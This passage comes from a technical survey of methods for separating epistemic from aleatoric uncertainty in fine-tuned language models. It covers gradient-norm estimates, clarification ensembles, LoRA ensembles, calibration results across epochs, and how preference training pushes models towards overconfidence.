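The cheapest weight-based estimate involves no training and no sampling. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, begin by splitting variance instead of entropy. Let p be the probability of a particular answer under one plausible setting of the weights. Over all such settings,

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

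If each model in an ensemble assigns a probability p to "yes", the average of p(1 − p) across the models is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of p is the epistemic part. For two models that assign 0.9 and 0.1, these are 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25.

Computing the variance of p normally takes many models. With only one, we can compute the gradient g, which lists how much p changes per unit change in each weight. If the plausible weight settings are close together,

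variance of p ≈ gᵀCg

where C is the covariance of the weights. C is far too large to compute for a language model. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, which makes C a constant multiple of the identity matrix. Ignoring the constant leaves

epistemic ≈ ‖g‖²  and  aleatoric ≈ p(1 − p)

For a longer answer, the method uses the gradient of the average token probability, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass. One model's probabilities still can't be split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on their own, but the gradient and the assumption about C provide the extra information needed.

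The equal-uncertainty assumption has some support. On small synthetic problems, where plausible weights can be sampled directly, the rank correlation between ‖g‖² and the sampled variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 in classification. Agreement was lowest for networks of intermediate size and rose again to 0.87 at about a million weights. The alternative is to estimate C from whatever text is available, since developers rarely release their training data. In a test with a small text classifier, estimates of C from a single topic made uncertainty look too low on that topic and ranked test texts less accurately than the equal-uncertainty assumption did.

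The results on language models are weaker. Across four models, the epistemic estimate predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. Adding the aleatoric estimate raised these to 0.61 and 0.63. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.69 and 0.55. A poor AUROC limits the epistemic estimate's usefulness but doesn't prove it wrong, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer without its weights being uncertain. The gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods that sample several answers.

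The ignored constant matters when comparing checkpoints because it is unknown and differs between models. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty therefore has no absolute meaning, and neither does a difference between two models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from three models' estimates, and it did no better than chance on the fourth.

Concentrating probability on one answer also lowers the estimate directly. For a yes/no question, the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the model's raw score. If training raises p from 0.9 to 0.99 and the score stays equally sensitive to the weights, ‖g‖² falls by a factor of about 83. A team could easily mistake this drop for new knowledge, so the estimate is better suited to ranking questions within one checkpoint than to comparing checkpoints.

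*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the gradient estimate on reasoning text, on the grounds that mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. That is true of mutual information over all the weights, but a LoRA ensemble avoids the problem by measuring it over the adapters alone.

### Clarifying the question

Many developers have no access to a model's weights, but they can always change the question. In *clarification ensembling*, from Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, a language model writes several clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US." The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and the answers are grouped by meaning to give a distribution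 for each clarification. The decomposition has the same form as before:

entropy of the average = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification

The interpretation is reversed. Mutual information now measures aleatoric uncertainty, because the answers differ only when the question could mean different things. The average entropy remaining after clarification estimates epistemic uncertainty.

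Suppose a question about who is president has two clarifications, one for the US and one for France. If a model names the correct president for each with certainty, the mutual information is 1 bit and the remaining entropy is zero. If it instead gives each of the two names a probability of 50% whichever country is specified, the mutual information is zero and the remaining entropy is 1 bit.

This method works only if all aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question. No clarification will settle whether a fair coin lands heads, so the method would count that one bit of uncertainty as epistemic. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty left after clarification differs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they concentrate on the aleatoric part. The clarifications must also narrow the question's meaning. If they are only rewordings with the same meaning,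 disagreement between the answers reflects a fault in the model, its sensitivity to wording, rather than ambiguity in the question.

Hou and colleagues tested the aleatoric estimate on AmbigQA, whose questions people have labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous. With GPT-3.5 answering the questions and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the estimate separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. Using clarifications written by people raised the estimate's AUROC to 0.90, so much of the remaining error comes from the model that writes the clarifications. An ensemble that varied the examples in the prompt scored only 0.54, but this is weak evidence about LoRA ensembles, whose members have different weights.

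All of the extra computation happens at inference. With five clarifications and ten answers to each, the model has to generate 50 answers per question, plus one call to generate the clarifications.

### A larger model or a probe as the reference

The larger-model method described earlier labels a small model's uncertainty as epistemic where a larger model is confident about the same token. It needs only one pass through each model, but both must be available. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the small model's internal activations. After training, the probe no longer needs the larger model and adds almost no computation to a normal pass.

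A probe could score well by using trivial cues, because the small model's entropy correlates strongly with the large model's and tokens after a full stop tend to have high entropy in both. The researchers therefore trained each probe on tokens within a narrow band of small-model entropy and balanced the two labels for each preceding token. Probes trained on Wikipedia still performed well on code, foreign-language text and forum posts, which suggests that the activations contain information about what is knowable that the entropy alone does not provide. However, the probes missed too many cases of epistemic uncertainty in realistic, unbalanced text to be practical.

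The same researchers also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They added one of the model's own candidate answers to the prompt as if it were established fact, then asked the question again. For example, a model completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" with Sweden, Norway or Europe at probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When the prompt states that the answer is Sweden, the probability of Sweden rises to 0.9, and entropy falls from 1.52 to 0.57 bits. For "Sweden has beautiful", adding "landscapes" to the prompt should change the prediction much less, because other endings remain acceptable. On LLaMA models, the method gave an AUROC of about 0.70, against 0.55 for entropy alone. It failed on Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt.

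*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses internal activations, for tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt. The researchers have to choose the layer and the number of attention heads separately for each model.

Alignment training can make all these references misleading. An aligned larger model may be confident because training removed acceptable alternatives. Comparing the two models would then mislabel the small model's correct spread over those alternatives as epistemic uncertainty. A base model is a safer reference. A probe trained on one checkpoint also needs checking on the next, since fine-tuning changes the activations it relies on.

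### How the methods assign the same uncertainty to different sources

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* notes that the same difference between outputs can be epistemic from one point of view and aleatoric from another. The table shows how this happens in four simple cases, assuming that every clarified question about a president gets a firm answer and that the larger model spreads its probability over several countries when the question names no country.

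| Case | Actual source | LoRA ensemble | Clarifications | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the president of this country?", where each adapter assumes a different country | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| A fair coin, where every model gives 50% | Aleatoric | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| A Swahili word that only the larger model knows, where every adapter gives 50% | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic |
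| A word that no model knows, where every model gives 50% | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

Every method makes at least one mistake. The ensemble's label for the president question is partly defensible, because more fine-tuning data might establish which country users usually mean. The Swahili word is a clearer failure, because the adapters all lack the same information and so their predictions don't differ.

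Combining a LoRA ensemble with clarifying questions helps separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If the ensemble members disagree about a question but agree once it is clarified, the problem was ambiguity. If they still disagree, the model probably lacks knowledge. If they agree on a 50/50 split both times, neither method can distinguish real randomness, such as a coin flip, from missing knowledge, such as the meaning of an unknown word, and the developer needs a stronger model or independent answers from people.

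### Better calibration is not evidence for the split

Most published comparisons of Bayesian adapters measure calibration. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes with adapters of rank 8, using ten members or draws for the methods that need them. The table gives the ECE with 640 training examples on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense.

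| Method | ARC-Challenge, 0.6B model | ARC-Challenge, 8B model | Winogrande, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.363 | 0.079 | 0.227 |
| Single adapter, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.028 | 0.126 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.348 | 0.079 | 0.225 |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.245 | 0.065 | 0.198 |
| Laplace | 0.057 | 0.429 | 0.189 |
| TFB | 0.224 | 0.065 | 0.199 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.108 |
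| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 0.036 | 0.125 |

BLoB was the most consistent Bayesian method here, and with a single training run it beat the ensemble in every column. Laplace did well on the small model but very badly on ARC-Challenge with the 8B model. It got 88% of those questions right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.12 of its ECE of 0.429, and most of the error was underconfidence.

The temperature scaling row is the most informative because it shows that a method can have an excellent ECE without being able to separate the two uncertainties at all. Temperature scaling divides all of the model's raw scores by one number, fitted on separate labelled examples. It came close to BLoB or beat it on ARC-Challenge with the larger model, but its mutual information is zero on every question because it uses only one set of weights.

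The advantage of Bayesian methods also depends on how much training data there is. As the Winogrande training set grew from 160 to 10,234 examples, the 8B model's ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.053 with a single adapter and from 0.126 to 0.035 with BLoB. The gap between them shrank from 0.138 to 0.018.

Results on other models vary. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs*, measured ECE on ARC-Challenge with Llama-2-7B. It was 0.194 for a single adapter, 0.102 for an ensemble, 0.181 for Laplace and 0.061 for their own method, which mixes several adapters. They describe the mixing weights as epistemic uncertainty, but they train those weights to match whether the model's answer agrees with the label. The score would therefore also rise on ambiguous questions, where a good answer may differ from the single label.

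Samplawski and colleagues come closest to testing mutual information itself in an experiment on choosing training data. In each round, Bayesian methods picked the ten unlabelled examples with the highest mutual information, while single adapters picked the ten with the highest entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace ended up assigning more probability to the right answers than the single adapters did. This is encouraging, since examples that reduce epistemic uncertainty should be the most useful for training. But the methods also differed in how they trained and predicted, and Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL did well partly because it resists overfitting. A cleaner test would train the same method on examples chosen by mutual information, by entropy and at random.

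Direct evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated comes from the AmbigQA test of clarifications, the probes' agreement with larger models, and the gradient method's agreement with sampling on synthetic problems. Each covers only part of what a developer needs. Tomov and colleagues (2025), cited by Grünefeld and colleagues, found that existing epistemic estimators fell to near chance when questions had substantial aleatoric uncertainty, so tests against known answer distributions are needed.

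### Errors learned before fine-tuning

All adapter methods are limited because their members start from the same pretrained weights. Wang and colleagues point out that this removes an important source of variation and makes the members strongly correlated. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of image segmentation, describes a LoRA ensemble as exploring only the functions near the starting weights. Laplace, TFB, BLoB and *Bayesian-LoRA* have the same restriction because they keep the base weights fixed and put uncertainty only on the adapter.

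Suppose a base model assigns 95% probability to a common misconception, and a developer fine-tunes five adapters on unrelated customer-service conversations. All five will probably still assign it about 95%, so mutual information will be close to zero and the remaining 0.29 bits of entropy will count as aleatoric. The ensemble measures how much the fine-tuning data left undecided, given what the base model had already learned.

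*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) formally divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it can't. One of its examples is a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. The model is perfectly calibrated but lacks nearly all the knowledge that would improve its predictions. Several copies of it would agree exactly, so using them as an ensemble would misclassify all of that epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

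The shared start also affects how mutual information changes during training. Every B is zero at step 0, so all members are identical and mutual information is zero for every question, even those the base model knows nothing about. It can only rise from there, so an early rise is not evidence that the model has lost knowledge. It may just mean that the adapters have begun to differ.

Raising the rank lets the ensemble members differ more, but they still start from the same pretrained weights. Samplawski and colleagues found that rank had only a minor effect on their results. Detecting errors from pretraining requires a source outside the shared weights, such as separately pretrained models, a stronger reference model or questions with known answers. Separately pretrained models may still make the same errors if they learned from similar text.

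### Choosing a method

An ensemble measures uncertainty only about the training that its members repeat separately. If a team trains five new adapters on a single DPO checkpoint, the disagreement between the adapters reflects the new data, not the uncertainty that remains after DPO. Studying DPO would require running it five times from the same earlier checkpoint. Using adapters for those runs takes less compute, but it is a valid substitute only if DPO with adapters behaves like the full training run.

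| Access and budget | Method | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Clarification ensembling | Detects ambiguity in the question, not other aleatoric uncertainty |
| Weights, but no budget for training or sampling | Squared gradient norm | Ranks questions within one checkpoint only |
| A finished adapter and about ten passes per question | TFB | The chosen tolerance sets the amount of disagreement |
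| One training run and about ten passes per question | BLoB or ScalaBL | Most of the evidence concerns calibration |
| Five to ten training runs, and as many passes per question | LoRA ensemble | Misses errors shared with the base model |
| Token probabilities from a stronger base model | Larger-model labels, or a probe trained on them | Can't recognise what the stronger model doesn't know |
| Labelled validation data, with no need for a split | Temperature scaling | Gives no epistemic estimate |

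Comparisons between checkpoints should use the same number of members, rank, training settings and test questions. Comparisons using TFB should also keep the anchor data and tolerance the same. Clarifications are best generated once and reused for every checkpoint, because a new set could change the aleatoric estimate even if the model under test had not changed.

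## Tracking both kinds of uncertainty during supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually passes over the same examples several times, and each full pass is called an *epoch*. Balabanov and Linander give the most detailed record of how both uncertainties change between epochs. They trained a LoRA ensemble on multiple-choice questions and computed predictive entropy and mutual information for every test question during training.

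### A LoRA ensemble over ten epochs

The ensemble had five rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B. Each adapter trained for ten epochs on the 9,741 training questions of CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The learning rate was low to make the shift from underfitting to overfitting easier to see. The training loss included only the answer letter. To compute entropy, the researchers reduced the 32,000-token vocabulary to six outcomes: the five letters and any other token.

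They tested the ensemble on 1,221 held-out CommonsenseQA questions, 3,153 questions from the STEM part of MMLU, and 3,077 from its social science part. The 2025 version of the paper also lists MMLU training sets of 430 and 397 questions, but this ensemble did not train on them. Its MMLU results therefore show how training on everyday questions affects its answers to exam questions, not how a model learns from a few hundred examples.

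Validation loss on CommonsenseQA was lowest at epoch 3. After that, accuracy barely fell while loss and ECE rose, because the ensemble became more confident in its wrong answers. A single adapter's loss rose much more than the ensemble's, and ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 adapters had similar losses.

The gap between those losses measures disagreement. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* defines an ensemble's *spread* as the average loss of its members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. If one member gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74. The averaged probability is 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit, so the spread is 0.74 bits. The gap would widen after epoch 3 if the adapters became confident in different answers.

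### Reading entropy and mutual information together

Balabanov and Linander plotted every test question by its predictive entropy and mutual information, with separate plots for right and wrong answers. A question can be high on both measures, low on both, or high only on predictive entropy. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy because the difference between them, average member entropy, is never negative.

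| Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Their label | What the members do | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Known-certain | Agree on one answer | All members make the same mistake |
| High | Low | Known-uncertain | Agree on a spread of answers | All members lack the same knowledge |
| High | High | Unknown | Favour different answers | Each member resolves an ambiguous question differently |
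| Low | High | None | Impossible | |

On CommonsenseQA, the right answers moved towards "known-certain", and by epoch 6 most had almost no uncertainty of either kind. Most of the remaining wrong answers had high mutual information. Balabanov and Linander conclude that the ensemble kept improving on most questions after its loss started to rise. They suggest that developers could use mutual information to filter out these errors, or to decide which kinds of questions to add to the training data.

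Many of the wrong STEM answers on MMLU were "known-uncertain" at epoch 3, and a large group remained so at epoch 10. Wrong social science answers had a wider range of mutual information and shifted towards "unknown" sooner. The researchers infer that the STEM questions are harder for the model, and that it more quickly forgets the material behind confusing social science questions.

The evidence for forgetting is indirect because the plots pool thousands of questions and don't show whether the model starts missing ones it used to get right. A direct test would track accuracy and mutual information over later epochs on the questions that the ensemble answered correctly at epoch 1.

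"High" mutual information is also relative here. The axes for epochs 1 to 6 are marked up to 0.2 for mutual information and 1 for entropy. For a question at those values, average member entropy would make up 80% of the uncertainty, so the decomposition would count most of it as aleatoric even though the question is labeled "unknown".

### Sharper predictions without new knowledge

Accuracy did not rise after epoch 3, so the claim that the ensemble continued to improve rests on its growing confidence in right answers and the high mutual information of its wrong ones. A uniform increase in confidence could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose two ensemble members answer yes/no questions, and we sharpen each one by lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.25, which raises its probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them.

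| | Members' probabilities of "yes" | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Question 1, after | 0.996 and 0.967 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Question 2, before | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Question 2, after | 0.84 and 0.16 | 1 | 0.35 |

Question 1 moves to "known-certain" and question 2 to "unknown", although neither member has learned anything or changed its preferred answer. A developer can check for this by rescaling the later checkpoint's temperature until its average member entropy matches the earlier checkpoint's, then recomputing mutual information. Any remaining change in mutual information comes from a shift in the members' preferences rather than from greater overall confidence.

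The comparison between right and wrong answers should also be limited to answers with similar entropy. Wrong answers tend to have higher entropy, which leaves more room for mutual information, so their mutual information could be higher on average even if it provided no information beyond entropy. Balabanov and Linander present histograms but give no AUROC for either measure, so it isn't clear how much a mutual information filter would improve on an entropy filter.

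Measuring disagreement between models may help. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* found that disagreement between separately trained models identified where those models departed from a stronger reference model better than entropy did, at least among the larger models tested. However, adapters on a shared base model disagree much less.

### Hard questions and ambiguous questions

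The "known-uncertain" label covers both noise in the data and questions that the model lacks the capacity to answer. This broad definition affects the STEM result most. One sample question in Balabanov and Linander is to find the values of c for which the ring Z₃[x]/(x² + c) is a field. Only c = 1 works, so none of the uncertainty about the answer is aleatoric in the sense used here. A larger model, or one trained on more mathematics, could remove that uncertainty.

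A sample question from CommonsenseQA has the opposite problem. It asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the labelled answer is "bank", but "department store" and "mall" are defensible. If entropy on such a question falls to almost zero, the ensemble has probably learned which answer the dataset labels correct. The "known-uncertain" label may therefore reflect missing ability on STEM questions, and the "known-certain" label may sometimes hide real ambiguity on everyday ones.

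Measuring how fine-tuning affects real ambiguity requires questions with a known spread of answers. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) used sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people as entailment, contradiction or neither. About a quarter were "contested", meaning their labels had at least 1 bit of entropy. The study trained four small text classifiers on the majority labels for five epochs. Loss on the contested pairs fell under full fine-tuning but rose under LoRA.

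After full fine-tuning, the predictions of one classifier, RoBERTa, also had an average entropy of only 0.17 bits, compared with 0.84 bits for LoRA at rank 4. The shares of clean, ambiguous and contested pairs imply that the human labels had an average entropy of at least 0.54 bits. If the model averages cover a similar mix of pairs, full fine-tuning removed most of the aleatoric uncertainty that a good model should have kept. The falling loss would have looked like progress, because confidence in the majority label lowers the loss.

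The rise under LoRA is harder to interpret. It was almost the same when Steele trained on the full distribution of labels (0.18 nats, compared with 0.17 for majority labels), so unreliable majority labels were not the cause. Steele attributes it to the adapter's low rank, because the adapter seems unable to fit both the clear and the contested pairs. A developer who sees loss rise on ambiguous questions during LoRA training can't assume the model is representing the ambiguity better.

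### How much disagreement adapters can show

Low mutual information is weak evidence that a question is "known" if the ensemble can hardly disagree in the first place. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measures this loss of diversity in small models trained on raw bytes of text. Some pairs of models trained separately from the start, while others shared the beginning of their training and then continued on the same remaining data in different orders. Let s be the shared fraction of training. The share of the independent models' spread that was lost roughly followed

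share lost = 0.857 × s^0.445

Sharing half of the training removes about 63% of the spread. Adapters trained on a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that updated all their weights from that checkpoint. The formula gives about 30% of the original spread for those full-weight pairs, so the adapters kept roughly 8% to 15%. Mistral-7B is far larger and the adapters trained on a different task, so the percentages may not carry over, but the reduction in spread probably does.

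*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that ensemble members trained on the same data differ only because of randomness in training. Disagreement among the five adapters therefore can't reflect how a different sample of 9,741 questions might have changed what they learned. Training each member on a random resample of the questions would add that source of variation.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that training settings control how much ensemble members disagree in two extreme cases. If training fully determines the prediction, the members converge and their disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. If training leaves some directions in weight space undetermined, their disagreement there comes from the random starting weights. In a case with an exact solution, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is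 the scale of the random starting weights and τ is the width of the prior. Doubling α quadruples the variance with no change in the data. Fine-tuning with early stopping falls between these cases, so a change in mutual information over epochs may partly reflect the learning rate or the starting weights. Runs being compared should at least share these settings.

### Whether more data or longer training lowers uncertainty

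If mutual information measures missing knowledge, more training data should generally lower it. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tested this by fitting

uncertainty ∝ N^γ

where N is the number of training examples. With γ = −0.5, four times as much data halves the uncertainty, and with γ = 0 more data has no effect. They fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, on subsets of the ARC science questions and of a set of paired questions from the website Quora, using a Laplace approximation over the LoRA weights. All the uncertainties stayed flat, and a poster by Rosso and colleagues gives γ as about zero.

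By contrast, when the researchers trained a GPT-2 model on modular addition, such as (a + b) mod 97, uncertainty fell steadily with more data, although the pattern became clear only after very long training. They suggest that Phi-2 had already been trained on so much text that a small fine-tuning set could hardly change its uncertainty.

The curve could also be flat because the Laplace method is unreliable (it gave erratic calibration in the comparison of Bayesian adapters described earlier), or because uncertainty rose on some test questions and fell on others, leaving the average unchanged. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* adds that such results describe only the part of epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble can detect. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing from the extra data. But it weakens Balabanov and Linander's suggestion that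 high mutual information identifies where more data would help most, because that suggestion assumes the estimate responds to data.

With very little data, estimated epistemic uncertainty can rise as examples are added, when it should fall. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with known true probabilities. With the smallest training sets, the models overfitted, became overconfident and had misleadingly low epistemic uncertainty. At around 2,000 to 10,000 examples, loss, calibration error and epistemic uncertainty all jumped, after which epistemic uncertainty fell steadily. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed at about 0.10 nats throughout. Many fine-tuning sets are in this size range, but these models were not fine-tuned language models, so the thresholds may well differ.

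Longer training can also worsen calibration in models trained from scratch. *Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) tracked GPT-2 models trained from several random starts. Their confidence was low and fairly well calibrated at first, but in later phases it rose while calibration worsened, especially on text unlike the training data. The similarity to the CommonsenseQA run after epoch 3 is suggestive, but ECE doesn't measure whether the members of an ensemble would have agreed.

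### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

A fine-tuning set usually mixes facts the base model knows with facts that are new to it, and the two affect the model differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 questions the models already answered reliably and 8,000 they never answered correctly. They also tested the models on known facts left out of training.

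Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights learned the question format in one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. This accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. Without the new facts in the training data, accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The study's larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same trends.

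New facts seem to interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the new entities had random identifiers instead of realistic names, a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier checkpoint's predictions cut the drop from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The checkpoint was taken after one epoch of training on known facts.

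These experiments measured accuracy, not uncertainty, but other work suggests the resulting errors may be confident. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on invented biographies. As soon as the models learned facts about the people in the training data, they also gave overconfident wrong answers about people they had never seen, though with less confidence than for familiar people. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that after a model learns a new fact, the answer becomes more likely even in unrelated contexts.

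Mutual information may miss such errors. If five adapters learn about Bergadena from the same examples, all five may place Milan in Greece, and the question will look "known-certain". But the adapters may disagree, which would expose the error, if the interference depends on random details of training. None of these studies ran an ensemble on the forgotten facts, so both outcomes are possible. A developer can find out which one occurs by setting aside questions that the base model answers reliably and tracking accuracy, entropy and mutual information on them at every epoch.

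The timing of the damage also varies. In the biography experiments, performance on the old facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Kaplan and colleagues saw accuracy decline as the model learned the new facts. Half of their training questions concerned familiar facts, which may have protected the model early on, since mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final damage in the biography experiments.

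Fine-tuning on familiar facts causes a different problem. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions from OpenBookQA, using six mixes of questions whose answers the model already knew and questions whose answers it didn't. When it trained only on known questions, its confidence kept rising after accuracy levelled off at about 200 steps, whereas the two rose together when it trained only on unknown questions. At step 600, confidence separated right from wrong answers better after training on unknown questions (AUROC 0.85) than after training on known ones (0.77).

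Training on unfamiliar facts can therefore improve calibration on the task while damaging older knowledge, and a validation set drawn only from the task would not detect the damage. Removing the familiar questions doesn't reliably fix overconfidence either. Dropping a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

### Larger models and free-form answers

Balabanov and Linander's results concern a single answer token from one model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* finds that disagreement among separately trained models shrinks slowly as model size increases. Its fitted exponents imply that disagreement falls by 17% to 37% when the models have ten times as many weights. A threshold for "high" mutual information set on a 7-billion-weight model would therefore probably be too strict for a 70-billion-weight one, although nobody appears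 to have repeated the epoch-by-epoch experiment at that size.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on longer answers. Token-level uncertainty and the branching factor fell for nearly all models and tasks. A measure of the range of complete answers fell clearly in mathematics, coding and sentence completion, but not uniformly in open-ended writing. These comparisons do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty or show when the changes occurred during tuning.

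*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks free-form answers over ten epochs of fine-tuning. It tests 12 confidence scores on six models of up to 14 billion parameters, using translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The paper measures how well each score ranks answers by quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. It calls this calibration, but the measure, like AUROC, doesn't show whether the confidence values are accurate.

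Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant. The base model's scores did not predict whether a combination would get better or worse. Between epoch 1 and the final checkpoint, 110 combinations got worse, but only two of those declines were significant. Much of the reliable change seems to come in the first epoch, when the model switches from continuing text to answering questions. Individual scores could still fall by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

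Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement between repeated outputs tended to become underconfident. Most of the agreement scores used dropout, which varies the model somewhat as an ensemble does. This pattern is loosely consistent with adapters becoming confident in different answers. However, agreement scores also fall when only the wording changes, so they don't measure epistemic uncertainty cleanly.

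### The pattern from underfitting to overfitting

For a LoRA ensemble on questions with short, fixed answers, the results suggest the following pattern.

| Measure | Underfitting | Best fit | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Falling | Lowest | Rising |
| Accuracy | Rising | At or near its highest | Roughly flat |
| ECE | Low | Starting to rise | High |
| Entropy on right answers | Moderate | Low | Close to zero |
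| Mutual information on right answers | Rises from zero, then low | Low | Close to zero |
| Mutual information on wrong answers | Rises from zero | Mixed | Higher than on right answers |

The best-supported finding is that the gap between confidence and accuracy grows during training. This happened in Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, in Llama3-8B on familiar questions and in GPT-2 trained from scratch, but training on unfamiliar questions kept confidence and accuracy closer together. The fall in entropy on right answers is also well supported, whatever its cause.

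Mutual information must start at zero, as explained earlier, but the evidence for how it later behaves on wrong answers comes from one model and one training set, without controls for entropy or general sharpening. Mutual information could also plausibly be low on wrong answers when the training set is small or when all ensemble members learn the same mistake.

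## Checking whether preference training made the model overconfident

Fine-tuning for too long can make a model overconfident, as in the CommonsenseQA run after epoch 3. Preference training can do so even without overfitting, because its objective favours certainty. The basic check is to compare confidence with accuracy before and after preference training, on questions with one right answer.

### Log loss and reward favour different levels of confidence

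Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two possible answers, and the answer it prefers is right 80% of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of c, its expected log loss is

−0.8 log₂ c − 0.2 log₂(1 − c)

This is lowest at c = 0.8, where it equals 0.72 bits. At c = 0.99 it is 1.34 bits, because each wrong answer now costs so much. Suppose instead that the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

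0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

which is 0.68 at c = 0.8 and reaches its maximum of 0.8 at c = 1. The model earns most by always giving the likelier answer, but its probabilities then hide the fact that one answer in five is wrong.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the SFT checkpoint. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales, where β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the model's confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.88 if β is 1 and to 0.9994 if β is 0.1. The penalty limits overconfidence but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

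DPO is a less obvious case because it does use a log loss. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that the loss applies to the preference between two answers and not to the answers themselves. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it is

−log σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of A against B relative to the reference model. If judges prefer A in 80% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.8. The odds of A against B have then grown by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is about a million for β = 0.1. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated about which answer judges prefer and almost certain about which answer to give. Real training usually stops long before this optimum, so the size of the effect has to come from experiments.

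### Calibration as the absence of easy improvements

The same answer can be worded in many ways, so a theory of calibration has to account for meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. A model is *semantically calibrated* if the largest group is right on about 70% of the questions where the confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other confidence level.

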